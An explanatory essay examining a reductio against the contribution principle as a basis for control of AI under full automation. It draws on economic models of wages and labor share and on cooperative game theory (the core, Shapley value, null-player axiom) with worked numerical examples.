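# Human marginal contribution under full automation and claims to AI based on contribution

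## The argument and the ideas it uses

The contribution principle is the claim that people are owed rewards, or a say, in proportion to what they contribute to a joint product. Most people know it as an idea about pay, but it is also applied to authority, as when the people who do a firm's work claim a voice in how the firm operates. If AI systems came to do most productive work, nearly everyone would contribute almost nothing relative to the total. Under the principle, they would then have almost no claim to a say over the AI systems they depended on. Some take this result as a reason to give up the principle, at least for deciding who controls AI.

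A town with one large factory illustrates the reasoning. A thousand residents work there, and their wages support the shops, the school and the clinic. When the residents want a say in what the factory makes, how late it runs and where its profits go, they can argue that it makes nothing without them. Over some years, the owners bring in AI systems and machines, first in the warehouse, then on the production line, and finally in maintenance, purchasing and design. The factory then runs with nobody from the town working there, and it makes far more than it used to.

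Somebody still has to decide what the factory is for. It could keep making kitchen equipment, switch to weapons, or make whatever its owners want for themselves. The residents live next to it and rely on its goods as much as ever, but they no longer contribute to it, so if a voice depends on contribution, they have none. Anyone who finds that outcome unacceptable has some reason to think that contribution was always the wrong ground for their voice. In the argument about AI, the factory stands for the whole economy and the residents stand for nearly everybody.

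### The terms

A person's marginal contribution is how much total output would fall without them, once everyone else had rearranged the work as well as possible. If v(N) is the most that a group N can produce, and v(N − i) is the most it can produce without person i, then the marginal contribution of i is v(N) − v(N − i).

In an example with invented figures, the factory has a thousand workers before automation and produces goods worth $100 million a year. When one worker leaves, the others change shifts and cover most of the gap, so output falls by $60,000. That is the worker's marginal contribution, 0.06 percent of the total. If all the workers left at once, nobody could cover for them and the factory would lose the whole $100 million. That is the workers' group contribution, the output that would disappear if the whole class withdrew together. It is larger than the sum of their marginal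 contributions, which is $60 million.

After automation the factory produces $6 billion a year. A resident who does no work there adds nothing to that. Suppose instead that the thousand workers had stayed on, each doing work that would otherwise take $60,000 of machine time. Each would add as many dollars as before, but only a thousandth of one percent of the total. If all thousand left, machines would take over their work at a cost of $60 million, so even their contribution as a group would be only 1 percent of output. A contribution can therefore stay the same in dollars and still become a negligible share of output, and that share determines what a person receives under a principle that distributes output in proportion to contribution.

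The contribution principle is usually a claim about desert, which is what a person deserves because of some fact about them. A full desert claim includes the person, what they deserve and the fact that makes them deserve it, as in "the welder deserves her pay because of the seams she welded." The relevant fact might be the person's contribution or their effort, and these can differ. Someone who works all day at a task that a machine does for pennies has made a large effort but a small contribution. Someone can also favor pay by contribution only because it gives people a reason to work, without thinking that anybody deserves the money.

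Full automation is a state in which AI systems and machines can do every kind of productive work that people do, whether or not people still do some of it. The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes this idea precise by considering how much compute (the computing resources that AI systems run on) it would take to replicate what a person does in each kind of work. If the amount is infinite, machines cannot do that work at all. He defines an economy as having developed artificial general intelligence once the amount is finite for every kind of work. A finite amount may still be large, in which case it can make better sense to leave the work to people and use the compute elsewhere.

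Restrepo counts physical work, assuming that computer systems can operate the necessary machinery. He also counts work such as therapy and nursing, where he supposes that enough compute could make up for any missing human touch. This last assumption is the easiest to doubt, because extra compute can't give a patient the presence of another person if that is what the patient wants. The scenario therefore fits manufacturing better than some kinds of care.

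The remaining distinction is between a share of income and a share of control. Control of AI means a say over what powerful AI systems are made to do and whom they serve. A person can have income from a thing without any control over it. Many companies issue shares that pay dividends but carry no votes, and the owners of the automated factory could send every household in town a monthly check without consulting them about what to produce. Conversely, a town council might have a veto over the factory's products and receive none of its profits. Restrepo mentions two ways to spread the gains from an automated economy, a universal income and treating compute as a public resource whose returns go to everyone. Either could make people comfortable, but would not by itself settle who decides what the compute is used for.

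### The reductio

A reductio is an argument that a principle is false because it implies something unacceptable. The one at issue here has three premises:

1. Under full automation, most people's contribution, even taken together, becomes negligible relative to total output.
2. If control of AI should go to people in proportion to their contribution, then people whose contribution is negligible have a claim to almost no control of AI.
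3. It is unacceptable that most people should have a claim to almost no control of AI.

Conclusion: the contribution principle fails as a basis for control of AI.

The first premise includes the words "even taken together" because each person's contribution is already tiny before full automation, which shrinks the combined contribution too. The welder in the old factory added 0.06 percent, and in a national economy her part would be far too small to notice. But she belonged to a large class of workers who together contributed most of what the factory made, so a proportional rule would have given them most of the say.

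That premise is an economic claim, and Restrepo's model supports it when the model also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. People's work then becomes a shrinking part of the total, and the labor share (the fraction of total income paid for human work) falls toward zero even though wages stay above zero. Restrepo remarks that if half of all people stopped working today the economy would collapse, whereas in the automated economy "we would not be missed." Without the growth in compute, full automation would still make people replaceable, but their contribution might remain a sizable part of the whole.

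The second premise only applies the principle as its defenders state it. "In proportion" means that a person who adds a millionth of the product has a claim to a millionth of the say. The premise is about what people have a claim to, not what they would actually get. A group might hold power by other means without any claim under the principle, or have a strong claim and no power.

The third premise is a moral judgment. It rests on the idea that AI systems able to do all productive work would affect nearly every part of everyone's life, from the food in the shops to the policing of the streets. People without a say over these systems would depend on the goodwill of those who had one. The premise rules out only a say close to zero for most of humanity, so someone can accept it without believing that everyone should have an equal say.

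If the first two premises are true, anyone who bases control of AI on contribution has to accept that most people have a claim to almost none of it. The third premise rules that out, so a defender of the principle has to reject one of the three. The conclusion is only about control, so a person could accept it and still think that wages should follow contribution. The argument is a reductio, so it requires only that the principle would have the unacceptable result under full automation, even if full automation never arrives.

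### Where the contribution principle comes from

The best-known economic version of the principle comes from the American economist John Bates Clark's *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899). Clark argued that free competition tends to pay labor and capital what each creates. An employer gains by hiring another worker as long as that worker adds more to output than the going wage. Employers compete for workers and bid the wage up until the last worker they hire adds an amount equal to the wage. Any worker of the same grade could have been the last, so Clark considered that amount the product of each of them. He thought haggling moved wages only locally and within narrow limits.

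Clark asked whether a workman who leaves the mill with his pay has left part of his own product behind. If workers regularly did so, he wrote, every right-minded man should become a socialist, and he offered his theory to show that free competition tends to prevent it. He set aside, as "pure ethics," the question of whether giving people what they produce is just in the highest sense. Fiorito and Vatiero nevertheless read him as holding that there is something ethical about paying factors of production their marginal products, and Clark's book supports this reading. He treats "to each what he creates" as the rule on which property rests, and he says that a society's honesty depends on whether it follows that rule.

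Socialists proposed a similar rule. The followers of Saint-Simon in France used early forms of the slogan "to each according to his contribution" in the 1820s and 1830s. Marx, in his *Critique of the Gotha Programme* of 1875, described how it would work in the first phase of a communist society. A worker receives a certificate for the labor he has given, less a deduction for common funds, and exchanges it for goods that took the same amount of labor to make. Marx expected distribution according to need to replace this rule later. In the socialist version only work counts as a contribution, so someone who lives off owning a factory contributes nothing, whereas Clark's capitalist contributes through his capital. If the factory were fully automated, Clark's rule would give nearly the whole product to whoever owned the machines, while the socialist rule would leave hardly anyone with a claim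 based on work.

Both versions are about income. Extending them to control requires the further premise that whatever earns a person a share of the product also earns them a share of the decisions. The reductio is an argument against the principle with this premise added.

### How far automation has gone by late 2026

Full automation remains a projection. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI in American payroll records through June 2026. They did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent below where it would have been had it kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed work, up from 15 percent a year earlier, though they warn that the data cannot show how much of the gap AI caused.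 The use of AI by firms is growing but is still far from universal. In the U.S. Census Bureau's survey of employer businesses, 17.3 percent reported using AI in the two weeks to November 16, 2025, and 25.0 percent in the two weeks to November 1, 2026, according to the figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*; the Bureau reworded its question shortly before the later survey, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Use has so far changed little inside most firms: when Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Forecasts diverge widely even for partial automation over a few years, let alone for full automation: those executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent within three years,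 while Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that it could remove about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five, a prediction that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) cite in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*

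## What full automation does to wages, the labor share and the need for workers

People often shorten the first premise of the reductio to "human contribution falls to zero under full automation." That could mean that one more worker adds nothing to output, in which case nobody would pay for the work. It could mean that the labor share, the fraction of all income paid as wages, falls toward zero. Or it could mean that output would hardly change if everyone stopped working at once, which is a claim about what workers contribute as a group.

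Even today, the labor share differs from the share of output that depends on workers. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, gives a labor share of about 60 percent. If all workers stayed home, though, the economy would lose far more than 60 percent of its output, because most machines and buildings produce nothing without people.

A hypothetical economy with 100 workers and 100 machines illustrates this. Its output is the square root of the product of the two numbers, or 100 units of goods. If one worker leaves, output falls by about half a unit, which is also the wage in a competitive market. Together the workers earn 50 units, so the labor share is 50 percent. If they all leave, output falls to zero, so their contribution as a group is the full 100 units. Economists call this kind of production multiplicative, because machines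 and workers multiply each other's effect and neither can produce anything alone.

### Restrepo's model

In Restrepo's model, full automation ends this dependence. Each kind of work can be done by people, compute or both. The amount done equals the human labor assigned to the work, plus the compute assigned to it divided by α (alpha), the compute needed to replicate one unit of human labor. If α for bookkeeping is 3, 3 units of compute do as much bookkeeping as one unit of human labor. Total output depends on the amounts of all kinds of work, with constant returns to scale, so doubling every amount doubles output. Restrepo assumes that α settles at a finite value for every kind of work and that compute grows without limit.

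He then distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and keeping order, from supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and judging court cases. Output cannot keep rising unless the economy does ever more of each kind of bottleneck work, or the value of an extra unit of it rises without limit. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while output keeps growing, without its price rising without limit. He offers the examples only as illustrations, since the boundary depends on what people in the future want.

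As compute grows, it ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people farmed and compute did everything else, the supply of everything else would grow while the supply of food would not. Extra food would become steadily more valuable until it was worth moving compute into farming. People might still farm alongside the machines, but the number of farmers would no longer limit the amount of food. Restrepo reconciles this with the principle of comparative advantage, by which trading partners gain when each concentrates on what it gives up least to make. He argues that a partner with enough resources makes both goods, and its costs then determine their relative price.

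Once compute does all kinds of bottleneck work, a worker is worth a certain amount of compute. Someone who does a task with an α of 3 frees 3 units of compute for other uses. People add most by doing whichever of their possible tasks frees the most compute, and Restrepo measures their work by that amount. If all work is bottleneck work, human work and compute simply add up:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Y is output, Q is compute, H is all human work measured in the compute needed to replicate it, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. If some supplementary work remains exclusively human, its value is a separate term. That term is always smaller than the value of the compute needed to replace the workers, because otherwise replacing them would be profitable.

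If each unit of compute adds A to output, a worker who frees 3 units adds 3A, and competition among employers makes that the wage. The wage stays above zero because compute is scarce, so replacing the worker would take compute away from another use. The wage cannot rise above 3A because employers would then rent the compute instead. Some jobs remain exclusively human because so many people are available to do them that hiring a person costs less than using compute. Workers in those jobs earn less than this limit.

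In the long run A and H stop changing, so total wages level off while output grows as fast as compute. The labor share is at most H / (Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows.

### An example with 100 workers

Let A equal 1, and suppose there are 100 workers, each worth 1 unit of compute. The table shows what happens as compute grows.

| Compute | Output | Wage | Labor share | Loss if one worker stops | Loss if everyone stops |
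|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 99,900 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

As in the automated factory, each worker adds as much as before, but to a growing total.

The labor share now equals the share of output that would be lost if all workers stopped. In the multiplicative economy, workers received half the income, but all the output depended on them. With compute of 100 they still receive half, but the other half of output would continue without them. Replaceability alone therefore reduces workers' contribution as a group to what they earn in wages, and growth in compute then makes both a smaller share of the total. Formal rules of division such as the Shapley value and the core depend on what groups can produce on their own, so both changes affect their results.

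Restrepo's remark that nobody would miss us fits the last row of the table, where output would fall by 0.05 percent if half the workers stopped working, compared with 25 percent in the first row. He makes the remark while discussing meaning and purpose, because work has given people the sense that others would miss their efforts, as well as an income.

Restrepo compares brains with computers to show how small a part human work could become. He estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 flops (basic arithmetic operations per second), that all of today's computers together perform about 10^21, and that computing could eventually reach up to 10^54. Eight billion brains would come to roughly 10^26 to 10^28 flops, which is less than one part in 10^26 of that long-run maximum but far more than today's computers provide. On these figures, if AI systems learned to do every job tomorrow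 but needed as much compute as a brain, people would still account for nearly all the useful computation. Compute would have to grow about ten million to a billion times before the human share fell to 1 percent.

Replicating a job may take far less compute than replicating a brain, so these ratios are only a rough guide. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. This suggests that machine labor could become plentiful long before computers match the processing power of all human brains. However, those agents cannot do every job, so the estimate is not a count of replacement workers.

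Continued growth in compute is also an assumption. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) report that annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. They add that better algorithms can make up for missing hardware. Between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic progress improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. In Restrepo's model, a better algorithm lowers the compute needed to replicate a worker. H then shrinks relative to Q, so the labor share falls even without new chips.

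### Whether wages could fall

The table gives a constant wage but doesn't show how it compares with what people earned before. Restrepo argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI, because people could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce as they used to. With constant returns to scale, even a small group in the zone would produce as much per person as the whole workforce once did.

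Suppose ten of the 100 workers could make 1.2 units each by the old methods. Moving them to the zone would yield 12 units and reduce output in the rest of the economy by 10, so total output would rise by 2. In an efficient competitive economy, no such gain remains. The old methods must therefore yield no more than 1 unit per head, and workers as a group are at least as well paid as before. This holds for their total pay, but people with particular skills could still lose.

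The baseline in this proof is an economy with no compute at all, unlike today's. Thompson and colleagues consider it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. In Restrepo's own account of the transition, workers could also lose. While machines can do most bottleneck work but not all of it, the people who do the rest earn a premium because they are scarce. When AI systems learn the last task those people could do, the premium disappears and their pay drops to the value of the compute that would replace them.

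Korinek and Suh reached a similar result a year earlier in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. At first this helps workers, who concentrate on the remaining tasks and produce more with the machines' help. Eventually so few human-only tasks are left that people have to compete with machines for work. Output then becomes A × (K + L), where A is productivity, K is capital and L is labor, and the wage falls to A. In one of their illustrations, with ten times as much capital as labor, total wages start to fall when machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, and they drop by about 85 percent.

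Korinek and Suh call this a collapse, whereas Restrepo emphasizes that workers gain. Much of the difference comes from the starting point each uses for comparison. For a fixed stock of capital in Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is A when machines can do nothing, rises during partial automation, and returns to A when machines can do everything. A worker could therefore earn as much as before any automation and still have lost most of their pay since the peak.

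The no-AGI zone argument fails if production needs something scarce besides compute and people. For example, if data center owners outbid farmers for land, a zone for traditional farming can no longer produce as much as before. Restrepo acknowledges this exception, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor such as land or minerals to their model and find that this worsens the outlook for wages.

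To apply their formula to the 100-worker example, suppose the economy has 200 units of land and landowners receive a tenth of all income, so that output is (Q + 100)^0.9 × 200^0.1. As compute (Q) grows from 100 to 900 to 99,900, the wage falls from 0.90 to 0.77 to 0.48, while landowners' total income rises from 20 to 85 to about 5,400. Restrepo notes that wages and land income combined would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor." Humanity as a whole does own them, but that does not help a worker who owns no land.

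In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) argues that wages could fall too low to live on. He treats AI systems as additional workers. If their number grows much faster than the stock of factories, roads and other capital, each worker has less to work with and adds less to output. But AI systems could also build capital and speed up invention, which Barnett thinks may keep wages up for many years.

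He doubts that it can do so forever, because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of only 1 percent a year would, over 30,000 years, multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, adding AI workers to a fixed supply of land and energy lowers wages. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence, because people starved and the shortage of workers pushed pay back up. AI systems could keep working for no more than the cost of running them, which might be less than a person needs to eat. Comparative advantage ensures that people have something to trade, but not that they get enough for it to live on.

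Barnett puts the chance of wages below subsistence at about 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. These are personal guesses rather than calculated results. The reasoning depends heavily on scarce resources staying essential. With constant returns and nothing else scarce, Restrepo's zone would rule out this outcome for workers as a group. Low wages also need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, an article on the website of their company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off as wages collapse, because they also have other sources of income. A wage below subsistence is also above zero, so the worker still contributes something, though less than it costs to keep them alive.

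### Services that people value because a person provides them

All these results assume that machines can stand in for people. Thompson and colleagues doubt this for sport, where spectators care about human struggle and achievement. Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that even a mild preference of this kind could keep the labor share high. He gives consumers the following utility function, which measures their satisfaction:

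u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the quantity of goods that capital produces, and L is the quantity of human services, such as live concerts. Capital goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so people could live very well without the services. But human services stay scarce while capital goods become abundant. Once people have plenty of capital goods, doubling them again adds very little satisfaction, and their price falls faster than their quantity rises. With L fixed at 1, labor's share of spending rises from 9 percent when K is 1 to 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

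A labor share of 99 percent would not show that people were indispensable. When K is 10, removing every human service lowers satisfaction from 10.6 to 10.0, or about 6 percent. The labor share can be much larger than this loss because prices depend on how much people want a little more of a service, while workers' contribution as a group depends on how much everyone would lose without any of it. The 6 percent figure should be treated with caution, since units of satisfaction are harder to compare than units of output. Still, anyone who used this case to defend the contribution principle would have to explain why contribution should mean what people earn rather than what others would lose without them.

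Some evidence for the preference comes from an experiment that Imas describes in *What remains scarce after AGI*, in which participants offered real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they valued it much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print was much lower, but the price of the AI print was the same. Imas interprets this as a desire for connection with the artist. He thinks this desire could also preserve a job when machines do most of its tasks, for example if patients will pay extra for a doctor to deliver a diagnosis in person. But the experiment cannot show what share of their income people would spend on human work once machines could provide everything else, and Imas says economists lack the data to tell.

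Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to fall toward zero, mainly because people keep inventing new goods. Singers still receive a negligible share of spending, although an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would then spend nearly everything on singers. People instead invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Trammell makes the same point about Coca-Cola, whose original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as rivals introduced new drinks. If AI systems can both invent and make goods, people may never run out of new things to buy from machines.

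Human services, such as concerts, also take up time that people could spend on something else. Trammell illustrates this with a second utility function, (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L, where L is now the fraction of a person's time that goes to human services and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. Once N(1 − e^−K) exceeds 1, people do best by spending no time on human services, even if they are free.

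Human services would also compete with other things that stay scarce, such as beaches, historical artifacts and patented products. In lawsuits and wars, each side wants more than its opponent has, so spending on machines can keep rising however many there already are. The rich might compete for status by owning companies instead of employing servants. Even lasting demand for human services might benefit only a few star performers or leave the labor share below 5 percent, and Trammell notes that either outcome would change little for most people.

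Most of this evidence is analogy. Someone who tires of Coca-Cola can switch to another drink, but a person who wants human company may not accept a machine instead, however good it is. Singers in medieval Mongolia competed with goods made by other people, so their small share of spending is weak evidence about human work as a whole. Trammell accepts that the labor share could stay high, and his argument about new goods explains why it might fall better than it proves that it must.

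### The demand for capital

The economist Albrecht (2026) raises a different objection in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to an essay in which Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the labor share would go to zero. Albrecht says this could happen only if capital and labor were perfect substitutes, which he thinks would make labor worthless, or if capital grew without limit while workers still earned something.

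In the 100-worker example, perfect substitution does not make labor worthless. Compute can replace any worker one for one, yet each worker still earns 1, and when compute is 100, workers receive half of all income. Their share shrinks only if compute grows, so Albrecht's doubts about endless growth are the more important part of his case.

He argues from supply and demand that savers will pay for new machines only if the return covers depreciation, the value that machines lose each year, plus 3 to 5 percent a year as a reward for waiting. AI hardware becomes obsolete quickly, so he considers depreciation of 30 percent plausible. The return would then have to stay above about 33 percent no matter how many machines there were. If it fell below that, capital would stop growing, perhaps with 20 or 30 percent of income still going to labor.

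Whether the return falls depends on what else is scarce. In Restrepo's formula, another unit of compute always adds A, so a return that is high enough at the start stays high enough. With a fixed factor such as land, the return falls as compute grows, and Korinek and Suh show that capital then stops growing at a finite level. With the values from their main simulations, one unit each of labor and the fixed factor, and a tenth of income going to the fixed factor, their formula gives a labor share of less than 0.001 percent at that level. Raising depreciation from their 10 percent to Albrecht's 30 percent increases the share to about 5 percent. Albrecht's objection can therefore make a large difference, but labor can still be left with almost nothing even when capital stops growing.

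Machines become obsolete and lose value because newer ones do more for the same money, but this also means that a given amount of savings buys more computing each year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If that continued for long, the work machines could do might keep growing relative to human work, even if their owners wrote off old hardware every few years.

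### What remains of the first premise

Full automation alone does not establish the premise, since replaceable workers could still account for half of output. The premise also requires that machines can do many times as much work as people can, and that people do not highly value having a person do the work.

Under those conditions, most people's combined contribution is a negligible part of the total, even if each of them adds as much as before and earns a decent wage. A few famous performers might remain exceptions, but the result would still hold for everyone else. Trammell and Albrecht give reasons to doubt that the conditions are inevitable, but neither shows that they are impossible. The reductio does not require the conditions to come about, so its premise can remain conditional.

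## How formal rules divide output once workers can be replaced

The contribution principle requires a measure of what each person contributes, and there are several ways to measure contributions to joint work. Cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of how groups form and divide what they gain, has exact rules for turning contributions into shares. In an ordinary workplace, what workers should get depends on which of the best-known rules is used. Once machines can do all the work, these rules give the same result, which is zero for workers who can neither produce anything alone nor add to what the machines make.

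### One owner and four workers

A cooperative game is a list of what each group of people could achieve on its own. Game theorists call the people players, and they call the amount a group S could achieve its worth, v(S). Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games* that this description assumes outsiders cannot stop a group from producing that amount.

A hypothetical workshop has one owner and four workers. The workers produce nothing without the workshop, and the owner does not work there. Each additional worker adds less to output than the one before because the workshop gets crowded.

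| Workers present with the owner | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 50 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| Added by the last worker | | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |

In this game, a group that includes the owner can produce the amount in the table, and a group without her produces nothing.

In a competitive labor market, each worker earns what the last worker adds to output, as in Clark's theory. The wage is therefore 5, and the owner keeps 80.

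The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving and acting alone. Let x(S) be the total that the members of group S receive, and let N be the group of all players. A division is in the core if

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every group S.

This limits what each player can get. Everyone except player i must together receive at least v(N − i), since they could produce that without i. So i can receive at most v(N) − v(N − i), which is i's marginal contribution. In the workshop, a worker's marginal contribution is 100 − 95 = 5. If a worker received 6, the owner and the other three workers would have 94 between them, but they could produce 95 without that worker.

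The core includes every division that gives each worker between 0 and 5 and leaves the rest to the owner, so the competitive wage of 5 is the most each worker can get, and even that isn't guaranteed. In other games, the core is empty. Serrano's example is three people who divide a prize by majority vote, so any two can take everything. Whatever the division, some pair has less than the whole prize and could get more by excluding the third person.

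The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule in 1953. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time in a random order and that each receives whatever they add on arrival. The Shapley value pays each player the average of these amounts over all possible orders:

φᵢ = sum over all groups S that include i of [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S − i)]

Here n is the number of players and s is the size of S. The fraction is the probability that i's arrival completes exactly the group S.

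A worker in the example is equally likely to arrive first, second, third, fourth or fifth. She adds something only if the owner has already arrived.

| Worker's place in the order | Chance that the owner is there | Amount added if so | Average amount added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | | 0 |
| Second | 1/4 | 50 | 12.50 |
| Third | 1/2 | 30 | 15.00 |
| Fourth | 3/4 | 15 | 11.25 |
| Fifth | 1 | 5 | 5.00 |

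The last column averages 8.75, which is the worker's Shapley value. The owner adds 0, 50, 80, 95 or 100, depending on how many workers arrive before her, so she gets the average of those numbers, 65.

Serrano presents the core as a prediction of what people will settle on when they can form groups freely, and the Shapley value as a recommendation that those who contribute more to their groups receive more. He concedes that this may oversimplify. The distinction roughly matches the one between contribution as bargaining power and contribution as a moral claim.

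### Why the rules disagree before automation

The competitive wage and the core's ceiling both depend on what happens when one worker leaves and the other three stay. The Shapley value gives a worker more than 5 because it also counts the 30 or 50 she would add to a nearly empty workshop.

This is also why the Shapley division is unstable in this example. The owner and any three workers together receive 91.25, but they could produce 95 without the fourth. The workers' contribution as a group is the full 100, yet none of these rules gives them more than 35 in total. A union that withdrew all four at once could demand much more.

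The workshop is a small version of a model that Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, used to compare his rule with market wages. A landlord owns a cornfield, and n − 1 peasants own no land. If f(k) is the value of the crop that k peasants can grow, the landlord's Shapley value is

[f(0) + f(1) + … + f(n − 1)] / n

and the peasants share the rest equally. On a graph of the crop against the number of peasants, the landlord's part is proportional to the area under the curve and the peasants' part to the area to its left.

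The Shapley value does not always favor labor. Shapley remarks that the competitive wage may be higher or lower than the Shapley value, depending on the shape of the curve. Suppose each of the four workers added 25, however many were already there. The competitive wage would be 25, leaving the owner nothing. The Shapley value would give each worker 12.50 and the owner 50, because nobody can produce anything without her.

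A second version of the model divides the field among many small owners who also work on it. It assumes that with the same labor, half the land yields half the crop. Each person's Shapley value is then approximately

total crop × [A × (their share of the land) + (1 − A) × (their share of the labor)]

where A is the area under the curve as a fraction of the rectangle that encloses it. If a few workers can grow almost the whole crop, the curve rises steeply and then flattens, so A is close to 1. Labor is then rarely in short supply, and what people receive depends mostly on the land they own. Full automation takes this to its limit. If machines produce the full amount with nobody working, the curve is flat from the start, A equals 1, and labor has no weight.

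Shapley's glove game concerns trade instead of production. Each player has one glove, either right or left. A pair sells for $1, and a single glove is worthless. With eight right gloves and seven left ones, one right glove will be left without a match, so competition among the owners of right gloves drives their price to zero. The Shapley value, however, gives each owner of a right glove about 34 cents and each owner of a left glove about 61 cents.

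Shapley says his rule gives "some credit for the bargaining power of the 'long' side," the side in oversupply. If there are eight right gloves and seven left ones, two owners of right gloves could withdraw from the market and make right gloves the scarce ones. One fewer pair would be sold, but he considers the threat credible enough to raise the price of right gloves. The credit is small unless the two sides are nearly equal. With eight right gloves and one left glove, each right glove earns its owner only 1.4 cents.

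The credit also shrinks as markets grow. In Shapley's larger glove market, with ten times as many traders, the values lie closer to competitive prices. More generally, Serrano reports that when a trading economy has very many participants and none is large, the core contains only competitive outcomes and the Shapley value comes close to them. Adding workers to the workshop would not by itself remove the gap between 5 and 8.75, because there would still be only one owner. But in an economy with many competing employers, the Shapley value may offer workers little more than ordinary wages even before automation.

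### Two ways to automate the workshop

Now suppose the owner installs machines that produce 1,000 with nobody working. The workers' share under each rule then depends on what else they could do, as two cases show. The results in both cases follow directly from the definitions.

In case A, each worker can produce 5 alone, for example by repairing furniture at home. A group produces 5 for each worker in it, plus 1,000 if it includes the owner, so the owner and four workers together produce 1,020.

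A worker now adds 5 to any group she joins, so her Shapley value is 5. She would not accept less than 5, because she can make that alone, and the core's ceiling prevents her from getting more. The core therefore contains only one division, which gives each worker 5 and the owner 1,000. The competitive wage is also 5, because hiring her is worth that much to an employer.

Before automation, the rules differed in which of a worker's possible contributions they counted. In case A these contributions are all equal, so the rules all give the same division. Cooperation creates no surplus, because the five people produce 1,020 whether they work together or apart. Mathematicians call such a game additive, and the limit of Restrepo's model has the same form. Each worker earns 5, the same as the old competitive wage, but the workers' combined share of output falls from 20 percent to about 2 percent.

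In case B, the workers have no land, energy or tools of their own, so they can produce nothing without the owner's. They also add nothing when they use hers, because the machines would make something worth at least as much from the same materials and electricity. A group produces 1,000 if it includes the owner and 0 otherwise.

Each worker is then a null player, someone who adds nothing to any group they join. Her Shapley value is an average of these contributions, so it is zero. The core again contains a single division, in which the owner gets everything, because with any less the owner would do better producing alone. The competitive wage is also zero.

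The machines produce the same 1,000 in both cases. The workers are better off in case A because they can still make something without the owner. Case B is harsher than Restrepo's model, and even Barnett's forecast of wages below subsistence, because a worker still adds something in both of those.

Theorists apply the same rules to voting power. Serrano describes a parliament of 100 seats in which one party has 90 and five others have 2 each. A law needs 51 votes. The large party can pass any law alone, so the core and the Shapley value both assign it all the power. The small parties are null players even though they hold a tenth of the seats.

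But a small party isn't necessarily a null player. In another of Serrano's parliaments, two parties have 48 seats each and four have one seat each. Neither large party can pass a law without help, and the Shapley value gives every one-seat party a tenth of the power. A small contribution can count for a lot if others need it, but the owner in case B never needs the workers, so they get nothing.

### The axiom behind the zero

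Shapley derived his rule from four axioms, which are conditions that he thought a fair division should meet:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to everything that the whole group produces.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same.
- Additivity: if two games are combined into one, each player's payment is the sum of what they would receive in the two games separately.
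- Null player: someone who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. In case B, symmetry requires the four workers to receive the same payment, w, and efficiency then leaves the owner 1,000 − 4w. Both w = 0 and w = 200 satisfy these two axioms. Additivity links payments in different games but does not rule out either amount. Only the null-player axiom requires w to be 0.

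Shapley assumed as an axiom, rather than proved, that people who add nothing should receive nothing. Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null players, solidarity, and the egalitarian Shapley values*, say that the axiom indicates an absence of solidarity among the players. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, object that it would justify excluding unemployed people from national income and social security. Whether a zero share is unjust for these reasons is an ethical question, but anyone who wants to avoid it has to reject the axiom.

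Rejecting the null-player axiom is not enough to avoid the zero, because other axioms can also imply it. Serrano recounts a 1985 result by the mathematician and economist Peyton Young, who replaced both additivity and the null-player axiom with the requirement that a player receive the same in any two games where they make the same marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement again leads to the Shapley value.

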